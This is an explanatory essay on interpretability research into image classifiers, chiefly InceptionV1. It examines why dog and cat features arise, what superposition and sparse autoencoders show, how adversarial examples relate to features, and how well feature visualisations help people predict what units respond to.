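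The first term is the error in recognising a dog, and the second is the error in choosing the breed. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) uses this split to compare training on fine and coarse labels. Suppose that, for an image of a pug, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to all dog breeds combined and 0.3 to pugs. The error is 0.11 for recognising a dog and 1.10 for choosing the breed, or 1.20 in total after rounding. If all the breeds shared one label, only the error of 0.11 would remain.

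The dogs' contribution to the average error over the whole collection is therefore

share of dogs × (error in recognising a dog + error in choosing the breed)

Suppose a network recognises every dog but guesses the breed at random. With 120 breed labels, each dog photograph has an error of log 120, or about 4.8. Dogs add 0.57 to the average error if they make up 12% of the photographs, and 0.05 if they make up 1%. With a single dog label, they add nothing at either share. So once a network can recognise dogs, extra photographs of them have little effect on the weights unless the labels also make finer distinctions. Because the share and the breed error multiply, there may be no sensible way to separate their contributions. We also can't tell from the size of the error how many units the network will use to reduce it.

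Early in training, a feature's frequency matters more directly. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) considers a network that only has to tell cats from dogs. Such a network can reach a low error using the features all dogs share, which are also the most common in the photographs, and never learn the rarer features of single breeds. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves a version of this for an idealised network. With coarse labels, detectors for shared features grow faster than detectors for one subclass's features, by a factor roughly proportional to the number of subclasses. For 120 equally common breeds, that factor would be on the order of 120.

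This argument depends on how common the feature is, rather than the category. That fits Hertzmann's observation that household objects seldom appear in DeepDream pictures, even though ImageNet has many categories of them, perhaps because they look so unlike one another. All birds have eyes and beaks, whereas an umbrella and a saxophone have hardly anything in common.

The two explanations predict somewhat different units. Frequency should favour features that most dogs share, such as eyes, snouts and heads. Breed labels should add features that separate one breed from another. The head units that Olah and colleagues traced look like the first type. Görgün and colleagues found detectors for legs, ears and fur of particular colours, and argue that the colours are needed to tell so many breeds apart. But fur of a particular colour is also common in the photographs, and legs and ears help to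 recognise any dog, so these detectors match the predictions only loosely.

DeepDream pictures are a poor guide to the number of dog units in a layer. A pattern that gives 20 units an activation of 1 adds 20 to the objective, while a pattern that gives only one unit that activation adds 1. A layer with a moderate surplus of dog units can therefore produce pictures that show little besides dogs.

A clean experiment would train the same network on four collections of the same size and count the dog units in each:

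| | One label for all dogs | 120 breed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs are 1% of the photographs | Baseline | Effect of fine distinctions alone |
| Dogs are 12% of the photographs | Effect of frequency alone | Roughly ImageNet |

In a collection the size of ImageNet, the top right cell would have about 107 photographs of each breed. No published study seems to have tested every cell in the table, but several have changed the photographs or the labels.

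### Networks trained on other photographs

The animals that Mordvintsev and colleagues published in 2015 started from photographs and came from a network trained mostly on pictures of animals, whereas the images of buildings from the Places network started from noise alone. Hertzmann shows later DeepDream pictures from networks trained on places and on cars, and these have no such dogs either. Mike Tyka, who helped write the 2015 post, listed similar comparisons a month later in *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015) and called training on new collections the way to get more out of DeepDream.

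These pictures leave little doubt that the dogs come from the training data rather than from the design of the network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give more precise evidence, because they followed single units while the data changed. Their test uses a collection of images in which people have marked 1,197 kinds of thing, from colours to whole objects. It highlights the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the areas marked as, for example, dog:

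score = area that is both highlighted and dog / area that is either

A unit counts as a dog detector if its score for the dog label is above 0.04 and no other label scores higher. When AlexNet was trained on ImageNet and then on Places, a unit for white dogs in the last convolutional layer became a waterfall detector. Two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. When the order was reversed, several units became dog detectors, including one that had previously responded to hair.

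Slightly more than half of the layer's 256 units kept their label when the network was retrained, whether from ImageNet to Places or the reverse. Of the 117 that changed between ImageNet and Places, 47 switched to something with a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture and 18 to a similar colour. Retraining apparently reuses existing detectors for things that look similar, as pale, streaky fur and falling water do.

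The threshold of 0.04 is low enough that units like 143 can pass. Suppose dogs cover 10,000 pixels in the test images and a fur detector highlights 1,000 pixels, 600 of them on dogs and 400 on blankets and other animals. The score is 600 / 10,400, or 0.058, so the unit passes as a dog detector unless another label fits better. Some of the units that became "dog detectors" may have become fur detectors instead.

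Moving from Places to ImageNet adds dog photographs and breed labels at the same time, so it can't separate the two explanations. However, InceptionV1 trained only on Places had a unit in mixed4e that responded to both dogs and horses. The labels in Places name scenes, so a network doesn't need breed labels to form a unit that responds to dogs. The unit didn't separate dogs from horses, as one would expect without breed labels, but this is a single example.

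Even a network trained without dogs might have features useful for recognising them. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) removed every ImageNet category that belongs to one of the 20 classes in PASCAL, an older collection whose classes include dogs and cats. They trained AlexNet on the remaining 771 categories and then retrained it to find the PASCAL objects. It scored 57.8, compared with 58.3 after training on all of ImageNet and 53.8 after training on Places. But the score is an average over 20 classes, and the network could have learned about dogs during retraining.

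Research on faces has controlled more closely for how often a category appears in training. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) trained AlexNet on 662,619 ImageNet photographs after removing all those with faces. The network's fifth-layer activations still separated faces from objects with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary AlexNet. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied the number of faces in training. The more upright faces a network had trained on, the more its performance suffered when faces were upside down, an effect also known in people. If networks learn dogs as they learn faces, then some ability to recognise dogs comes from general features, and specialised processing grows with the number of examples.

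Cars in ImageNet offer a rough test of whether having many images of something matters without fine labels. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that ImageNet has 12,455 photographs of cars, more than Stanford Cars, which divides cars into 196 types by make, model and year. But ImageNet has only ten broad car categories, such as sports car. Networks first trained on ImageNet did only slightly better on Stanford Cars than networks that started from random weights. By contrast, ImageNet has separate categories for most of the breeds in a standard collection of cats and dogs. The result favours fine distinctions over frequency as an explanation for the many dog-like features, although accuracy was measured after further training, which can make up for features that were missing at the start.

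### Changing what the network must tell apart

Huh and colleagues tested the effect of labels more directly by training AlexNet on the usual ImageNet photographs with the 1,000 categories grouped into 127 broad ones. They then checked whether photographs with similar activations near the end of the network belonged to the same original category. On this test, the network was only about 15% less accurate than one trained on all 1,000 categories. This result counts against the idea that only breed labels can produce features that separate breeds.

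In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) report a similar result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They merged the classes into five pairs and trained a network until it fitted the merged labels. The activations of images with the same label became nearly identical, but clustering the images by the small differences that remained recovered the original ten classes. The structure of the images therefore shapes the features even when the labels don't reflect it.

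Fine labels may also matter less in a collection with many other categories. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), the benefit of fine labels shrank as the number of coarse classes grew from 5 to 20, and was negligible beyond 15. The paper conjectures that having more coarse classes already forces the network to learn most of the features it needs. If so, merging all the dogs in ImageNet into one category might remove fewer dog features than one would think, since the other 880 categories would remain. But the test used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, and measured accuracy on the coarse classes, for which breed-specific features may be little help.

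None of these experiments counted units. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* studies how well networks detect unfamiliar images, but it comes close to the right design for dogs. One of its networks trains on 100 breeds merged into a single class, along with 99 classes of other things, and another trains on the same 100 breeds as separate classes. The second network trains only on dogs, so the two differ in their photographs as well as their labels, but adding the 99 other classes to the second network would fix that. Counting dog units in the two networks would then fill in something like the bottom row of the table.

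Only one experiment compared pictures, and it was small. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, trained one network to tell dogs from cats and another, of the same design, to tell dogs from planes, both on CIFAR-10. Dai then maximised each network's score for "dog", starting from four photographs of the other class and one image of random noise. The dog-cat network produced many dog heads and faces, while the dog-plane network produced a whole dog, with a body and legs.

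Dai's explanation is that cats and dogs have similar bodies, so the head best distinguishes them, whereas any part of a dog distinguishes it from a plane. The dogs came from the same collection in both cases, so their frequency can't explain the difference. Rhizome reports that a team in the 2012 breed contest had also focused on heads, looking for eyes and noses because dogs' bodies change shape so much that the head is the easiest part to find reliably.

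If Dai is right, the many heads in InceptionV1's pictures partly reflect the other animals in ImageNet. But Dai judged the pictures by eye, and they show what raises a class score in two networks trained on images only 32 pixels wide. The experiment is worth repeating on full-size photographs, with several networks for each pair of classes and with pictures of middle-layer units.

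## Cat-like features and units that mix cats with other things

The earliest known cat-like feature in InceptionV1 is unit 372, which is probably a whisker detector. It is in mixed3b, the only early layer with a unit numbered that high. Network Dissection, which automatically compares a unit's activations with hand-marked areas of images, matched it to the label "cat". But the researchers who sorted the early units into families concluded that it responds to whiskers that point left.

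The two findings are compatible. Network Dissection assigns labels only from a fixed list, and cats have whiskers, so a whisker detector can be mistaken for a cat detector, much as a fur detector can be mistaken for a dog detector. The unit covers at most 91 pixels, which is enough for one side of a muzzle in a close-up but seldom for a whole cat. The same researchers noticed that the method matched many other mixed3b units to whole objects, although the units looked like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes.

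### Five categories of cat

The official ImageNet list has five categories of domestic cat, numbered 281 to 285: tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian. Tabby and tiger cat describe coats rather than breeds. The next eight categories are wild cats, from cougar to cheetah. That makes 13 cat categories, compared with 120 for breeds of dog. About 0.5% of the training photographs are of domestic cats, and about 12% are of dogs.

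Telling the five kinds of domestic cat apart also reduces the training error only slightly. A network that recognises every domestic cat but guesses which of the five kinds it is has an error of log 5, or about 1.6, on each cat photograph. This adds 0.008 to the average error over the whole collection, about a seventieth of what guessing every dog's breed adds.

There are therefore probably few units that separate one kind of cat from another. Units that respond to cats in general are probably more common, because cats share eyes, fur and whiskers with dogs, foxes and many other animals in the collection.

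### The 2012 cat neuron

A network can learn to detect cats without labels. The best-known example is Google's "cat neuron", which became famous in 2012. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network trained for three days on 1,000 machines, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had three stages, and each filtered its input, pooled the results and evened out the contrast.

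Instead of predicting a label, each stage learned to rebuild its own input x. Training minimised this quantity, summed over all frames:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σ √(ε + p_j)

W₁ᵀx contains the filter outputs, and W₂ turns them back into an approximation of x. The filters form groups, and p_j is the total squared output of group j. The square root makes the penalty smaller when activity is concentrated in a few groups. Ignoring the tiny constant ε, a total squared output of 4 gives a penalty of 2 if it is all in one group and 4 if it is divided equally among four groups.

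The network had separate weights for every position in the image, unlike a convolutional network. The cat neuron therefore covers one fixed area and is not a whole channel. Le and colleagues resized their test images to fit that area.

They computed its preferred image with Erhan and colleagues' method, rescaling the image after each step to keep the overall size of its pixel values fixed. The result is a recognisable cat's face. The constraint contains no information about shapes, so the face can't have come from it.

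The neuron was a weaker cat detector than its fame suggests. The test set had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, so always answering "not a cat" would be right 64.8% of the time. The best neuron reached 74.8%, which still leaves about 7,160 mistakes. Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to score it, which slightly inflates its accuracy. But the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network, chosen and scored the same way, reached only 66.0%, so most of the improvement over 64.8% came from training.

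The same network had a neuron that detected human faces with 81.7% accuracy. When Le and colleagues removed all frames with detectable faces and retrained the network, the best neuron reached only 72.5%, no better than a simple template. Cat detectors presumably also depend on cats appearing in the training images, and cats are common on YouTube.

### A unit for cats and cars

Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to both cats and cars. *Feature Visualization* used a diversity term to make a batch of pictures for the unit, which showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the unit as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The dog head units that respond to heads facing left or right are not polysemantic, because these are two views of the same thing.

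The pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to each of these separately. A layout shared by cats and cars might add a little to the activation, but it can't explain the whole response. Two headlights above a grille do look a little like two eyes above a mouth. If the unit detected only that layout, though, two round spots above a bar would be enough to activate it, and the optimisation would gain nothing by adding fur or metal. The layout also doesn't account for the whiskers, which don't make an image more like a car, or for the legs, which have no pair of eyes.

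A single run of feature visualisation may show only one of the things that activate a polysemantic unit. If the best cat image gives an activation of 5 and the best car image gives 4, most runs could end with a cat, and the unit would look like an ordinary cat detector. Polysemantic units also make the weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for 25 different connections.

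### How cars end up in dog units

Olah and colleagues saw part of this mixing in the weights. One unit in mixed4c is a fairly pure car detector that responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equivalent unit, and the car signal goes to a number of units that seem mainly to detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues use the term superposition for storing a feature across several units that also serve other features. The network had already separated cars from dogs in layer mixed4c before it mixed them in the same units, so the mixing isn't a failure to distinguish them. They think superposition frees units for other tasks and works because cars and dogs seldom occur together.

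Four units are enough to show how a later layer can still recover the car. Let each unit detect one dog feature, such as a floppy ear, and let a car add half its strength to all four. A unit in the next layer detects cars by halving the sum of the four activations, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU:

| Image patch | Activations of the four units | Car detector in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| One dog feature of strength 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
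| A car of strength 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Two dog features of strength 4 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The four units store five features, and the car detector works as long as only one feature is present. When two dog features are present together, the detector responds even though there is no car. Superposition therefore works best for features that are usually absent.

Features can interfere less in a larger layer. A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If the car's signal were spread evenly over 100 units instead of four, it would add a tenth of its strength to each instead of half.

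Maximising one of the four units would probably produce a picture of a dog, because a dog feature raises the unit by its full strength, while a car feature of the same strength raises it by half. Producing a picture of the car would require maximising all four units together. Pictures of single units can therefore miss features that the layer represents, including cat features.

### Separating mixed units with sparse autoencoders

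A sparse autoencoder tries to find such combinations automatically. It rewrites the list of activations x at one position in the image as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its activation, which can't be negative, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than units. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

where x̂ is the rebuilt list of activations. The penalty, with weight λ, favours explanations that use little total feature activation.

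In the example with four units, a car gives the activations (2, 2, 2, 2). Four dog features with a strength of 2 each would rebuild this exactly, at a penalty of 8λ. One car feature with a strength of 4 and the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) would also rebuild it exactly, at a penalty of 4λ. If the training images contain enough cars, the autoencoder will therefore tend to learn a separate car feature. The usual loop can then make a picture of that feature by maximising f_i instead of a unit's activation.

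Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. The autoencoders recovered missing curve detectors and split some mixed units. Unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a leftover feature for both. A higher sparsity penalty weakened the leftover feature and strengthened the other two, which fits Gorton's suspicion that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder rather than a real feature.

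Another mixed3b unit, 376, responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It appears to separate into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle. This is the closest Gorton's examples come to an animal feature, but they were selected and are not a systematic test. The autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b also covered only one of each layer's parallel branches. Gorton later trained one on all of mixed3b and found that many features seem to be spread over several branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch misses part of them.

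For the middle layers, Bozoukov trained autoencoders on whole layers, with 16 features for every unit, or 8,192 features for the 512 units of mixed4a. These autoencoders keep only the 32 largest feature activations at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. Large autoencoders often contain many features that rarely activate. To reduce the number of such features, Bozoukov used the same weights to find the features and to rebuild the activations.

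Most of the species- or breed-specific features that Bozoukov describes are for dogs. Neither study decomposes unit 55, so it is unclear whether an autoencoder would separate it into features for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), another approach can split a convolutional network's mixed channels by inserting an extra layer whose channels each have a single meaning.

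### Cat features that no one can see

Some of the features that networks use to recognise cats may be invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. If y is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, the feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after someone makes the small change to each image that lowers y · f(x) the most.

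Suppose a feature f(x) averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the label y is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an invisible change to the image can move the feature by at most 0.1, the average of y · f(x) stays at 0.9 or more, so the feature is robust. If such a change can move it by 3, the average can fall to −2, and the feature then indicates the wrong animal. The feature is still useful on unaltered photographs, so ordinary training does not penalise its use.

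Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks really learn such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, here a ResNet-50.
2. For each training photograph, choose a wrong class, either at random or by moving one place down the list of classes.
3. Change the photograph very slightly until the classifier assigns it to the wrong class.
4. Label the changed photograph with that wrong class.
5. Train a new classifier on these images and labels only.
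6. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Each colour value changed by an average of at most about two levels out of 255, so to a person the new training set looked mislabelled. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet categories into nine classes. If the classes follow the paper's order, then in the version of Restricted ImageNet with labels shifted by one place, every image labelled "cat" looked like a dog, and every image labelled "dog" looked like an insect.

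| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, labels moved one place | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A classifier that learned only from the visible content of the one-place version would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. Dogs make up 58% of the categories in Restricted ImageNet. If each category has the same number of test images, a score of 64.4% means the classifier recognised at least 39% of the real dogs, even though none of the training images labelled "dog" looked like a dog.

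The evidence about cats is weaker because both accuracy figures are averages over all classes. Domestic cats make up only 2.5% of the categories behind the 64.4% figure, so a classifier could get every cat wrong and still reach it. In CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 43.7%, cats are one class in ten. Cats would be a surprising exception, but the averages don't rule it out.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed a noise image for each CIFAR-10 photograph until its activations near the end of an ordinary network matched those of the photograph. The resulting images didn't resemble the photographs, yet a new classifier trained on them reached 45.6% accuracy on real test images, where guessing gives 10%. When they used an adversarially trained network instead, the images did resemble the photographs, and the new classifier reached 84.1%.

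An unreadable image made from noise can therefore contain information that helps to classify real photographs. The constraints that turn noise into a clear cat's face may remove some of that information. Ilyas and colleagues criticise feature visualisation because such constraints hide features the network uses. A clear picture of a cat can still show some of what the network has learned, but it shouldn't be taken as a complete account of how the network recognises cats.

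### Replies and another explanation

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in their overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were initially sceptical but both reproduced the relabelling result.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the changes contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. A simple classifier limited to ten robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled images, so some visible information had leaked in. After training on the images with labels shifted by one class, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% in the table, from the shifted labels, is therefore better evidence for invisible features than the 63.3% from the random labels.

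Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not every invisible change contains useful features. Nakkiran's method pushes an image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping it in the right class for ten others. Both methods in this table fooled the original network more than 99% of the time, and both moved the CIFAR-10 labels one place:

| Type of change | Fools another network | New classifier's accuracy, true labels | New classifier's accuracy, moved labels |
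|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's changes, the new classifier learned almost entirely from the visible content, so it gave real photographs the wrong labels it had been taught. These changes exploit quirks of one network rather than features of the photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never meant that all such changes rely on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the changes that don't use such features "adversarial bugs". The noise in an unconstrained picture of a cat may contain both kinds of pattern, and a viewer can't tell them apart by looking.

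A third commenter, Eric Wallace, found that a classifier trained on another network's ordinary mistakes can also work on real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues suggest why in their reply. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network can learn the same association from that label. They think the same process occurs in their own experiment, since in both cases the wrong labels pass on features the first network had learned.

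Superposition could also explain invisible cat features without requiring them to be separate features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the fact that features stored in the same units interfere slightly. Suppose a cat feature overlaps with 200 unrelated features by 0.02 each. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.002 to the cat feature, but raising all 200 by 0.1 adds 0.4. The change looks like noise because the 200 features are unrelated to one another. On this account, a speckled image and a photograph of a cat could activate the same cat feature, and the feature might be easy to understand even though the speckled image isn't.

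The evidence is strongest in very small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to small changes rose with superposition, but drew no firm conclusion about how much superposition explains this vulnerability in practice. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units and found broadly the same relationship. Adversarial training then reduced both the vulnerability and the superposition.

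Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-size image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used the error of sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure for ResNet-18. The more resistant a network was to small changes in its input, the more accurately an autoencoder with the same number of active features could rebuild its activations. Less superposition would produce this result, but adversarial training may also simplify the activations in other ways. Gorton and Lewis also could not reduce superposition in ResNet-18 to test whether doing so made the network harder to fool.

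## Testing whether a picture means what it seems to mean

Unit 409 of mixed4b, written 4b:409, responds strongly to photographs of dogs' heads, but this doesn't prove that it detects heads. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah raises two other possibilities. The unit might detect only snouts, which rarely appear in photographs without the rest of the head, or it might detect a kind of fur that grows only on heads. An optimised picture helps to choose between these explanations, but it can also mislead, so more checks are necessary.

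### The checks in working order

Olah and colleagues worked out their checks on the curve detectors of mixed3b. After making an optimised picture, one can go through six more steps, roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious:

1. Look at real images with high and moderate activations. The ImageNet photographs that activated a curve detector most strongly reliably showed a curve at the expected angle. Those with moderate activations mostly showed less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
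2. Make synthetic test images. Olah and colleagues drew curves with various angles, curvatures and backgrounds. Each detector responded only near its own angle, and responded weakly at most to straight lines and sharp corners.
3. Rotate the images. As they turned a photograph that activated one curve detector, its response faded and the detector for the next angle began to respond.
4. Read the weights that feed the unit. These contained a recognisable method for detecting a curve and no sign of a second cause of activation, although many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.
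5. Find the units that use it. The curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect.
6. Rebuild the circuit. Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detectors work, and the result behaved much like the original.

Photographs with moderate activations need checking too, because a unit's second meaning may appear only there. Suppose that one in 200 of these photographs shows something unrelated, such as the front of a car. A random sample of 50 would have a 78% chance of including none of them, and it would take a sample of about 600 to bring that chance down to 5%. Olah and colleagues accept that their checks can't rule out a rare second cause, and conclude only that any second cause must be rare or produce weaker activations.

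Rebuilding the circuit is the most demanding check, because choosing the weights requires a precise explanation. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, ending in curve detectors. A working copy shows that the explanation gives one way to detect curves. Showing that the network detects them the same way still requires comparing the explanation with the learned weights.

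Few people will do this much work for a dog's head, which depends on many more units. Olah estimated at the time that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, covering about 80% of the early layers.

### Is unit 4b:409 a head detector?

Olah bases his answer on the optimised picture, which combines a snout, eyes and fur in a single structure. This counts against both narrower readings, because if eyes had no effect on the unit's activation, the gradient would not produce them. Photographs can't provide this evidence, because dogs' eyes, snouts and fur nearly always appear together.

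A picture made by gradient ascent doesn't show how much each part of it contributes to the unit's activation. Suppose a snout adds 10 to the activation and a pair of eyes adds 0.5. Gradient ascent would still draw the eyes, since 10.5 is more than 10, and a unit that responds almost entirely to snouts would look like a head detector. Pictures for fur detector 143 showed eyes in this misleading way until the optimisation included a diversity term, so generating a batch of diverse pictures is a sensible next step for 4b:409 too.

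Altered photographs can then measure the contribution of each part. The three readings predict different results:

| Test image | If the unit detects snouts | If it detects head fur | If it detects heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | High | High | High |
| Only the snout visible | High | Low | Reduced |
| Snout covered, rest of the head visible | Low | High | Reduced |
| Only fur from the head | Low | High | Low |
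| All the parts, with the snout above the eyes | High | High | Reduced |

To find out whether the unit responds to a combination or just adds up the parts, one can compare four images:

d = a(snout and eyes) − a(snout only) − a(eyes only) + a(neither)

Here a is the activation. If d is zero, each part adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. If the four activations are 9, 3, 1 and 0, then d is 5, and more than half of the response to the full image comes from having both parts together. The last row of the table is still needed, because a unit could require both parts regardless of where they are.

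When a grey square covers part of a photograph, the edge of the square may itself activate or suppress the unit. Covering an equally large area of the background as a control helps to measure this effect. For dog head detectors, Olah and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by rendering heads from a 3D model at different angles. A 3D model would also let researchers change one property at a time, for example by giving the same head a smooth surface instead of fur.

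Rotation works differently for head detectors than for curve detectors. A detector for heads in any pose should keep responding as the head turns from left to right. Turning the photograph upside down is more informative, because it keeps the fur and snout but puts the eyes below the nose. A large drop in activation would favour the interpretation that the detector responds to whole heads, although a snout detector might also prefer upright snouts.

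The weights are more direct evidence, because each input adds its activation times its weight to the unit's total. If snout units contribute 6 on a typical dog photograph, eye units 3 and fur units 1, then snouts matter most, but "snout detector" would be too narrow a label. These products are a better guide than the weights alone, because a large weight contributes nothing when the unit it comes from is inactive. The positions of the weights also matter, since a head detector should have its positive weights for eyes above those for snouts.

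Finally, researchers can remove a unit and see what the network gets wrong. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Removing unit 4b:409 would show what the network uses it for, but not which part of the head activates it.

Nobody seems to have published this whole series of tests on 4b:409. "Dog head" is still the best of the three labels, because the picture contains parts that neither narrower label would explain. It is unclear how much the unit's response depends on those parts being in the right places, and testing it on the scrambled heads would be the quickest way to find out.

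### Predicting activations from pictures

Most people who look at published pictures will never run such tests. Several experiments have measured how much the pictures alone help people predict what a unit responds to.

The first test came from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine images that produce high activation in a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that produce low activation. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and participants had to choose the one with the higher activation. The reference images were either optimised pictures or photographs from ImageNet.

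Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

In a second experiment, 23 people were 72% accurate with optimised pictures and 91% accurate with photographs. Accuracy fell to about 65% and 73% when they saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications. People familiar with image networks did no better than others. Units hand-picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative, but the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate difference.

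Photographs may have an unfair advantage, since the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, which is a good reason to use photographs in the test. But the task doesn't show whether participants understood why a unit responds. Someone who sees nine dogs' heads and then chooses the photograph with a dog's head will be right whether the unit detects heads, snouts or fur.

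### Covering part of a photograph

A later experiment came closer to distinguishing between such interpretations. In principle, optimised pictures should be well suited to this, because they contain only what raises the activation, whereas photographs also contain things that often appear alongside it.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square of the same size, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to snouts should choose the copy in which the snout is visible.

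In the experiment, 323 online participants each saw one type of reference image or none. Those who saw optimised pictures chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no reference images. Participants scored 66% or 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised pictures, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.

| Task | Optimised pictures | Photographs | No reference images |
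|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | – |
| The same task, with one reference image | 65% | 73% | – |
| Choosing between two covered copies | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

People scored 60% without knowing anything about the unit, and a simple rule, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, reached 63%. The pictures added about eight percentage points to the 60% and had no clear advantage over photographs. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain these results, since the study's two first authors took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

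The size of the squares limits what this result can show about parts of a head. Each square was 90 pixels wide, wider than the whole receptive field of a mixed3a unit, and could easily cover a dog's eyes and snout together. The task therefore mostly tests whether people can find the important area of a photograph, and much less whether they know which detail within it matters. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that fixed-size squares limit the test's precision. Smaller patches would suit the question about 4b:409 better.

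Newer kinds of picture may help more. Fel and colleagues repeated the task with 174 participants, using pictures for output units of two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Participants did better with MACO pictures, which fix the strength of every wave, than with the older Fourier pictures, which were not significantly better than no pictures. But the study didn't include photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO pictures help as much as photographs do. It also tested only units that stand for whole classes. A participant who recognises a shark in the picture can look for the shark, but this shortcut isn't available for most middle-layer units.

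Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge pictures in three ways. VITAL, a method that matches the activations of real images, did best each time. In the first part, participants rated how well a picture fitted the name of its class. In the second, they compared pictures of units inside the network with the image patches that activate those units most. VITAL had an advantage in the second part because it uses such patches to make its pictures, so a high rating may show only that it reproduced them well.

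The third part is more convincing, because participants had to describe class pictures without knowing the answer. Görgün and colleagues used a language model to score how close each description was in meaning to the class name. The median score for VITAL was more than 0.2 above those of the other methods. This shows that people can recognise the class, but it doesn't show what a picture must contain to activate a unit.

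### Larger networks and harder tests

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used Borowski and colleagues' task on nine networks and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and the study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Larger networks could in principle be easier to interpret, because they have more units and less need to mix several features in one.

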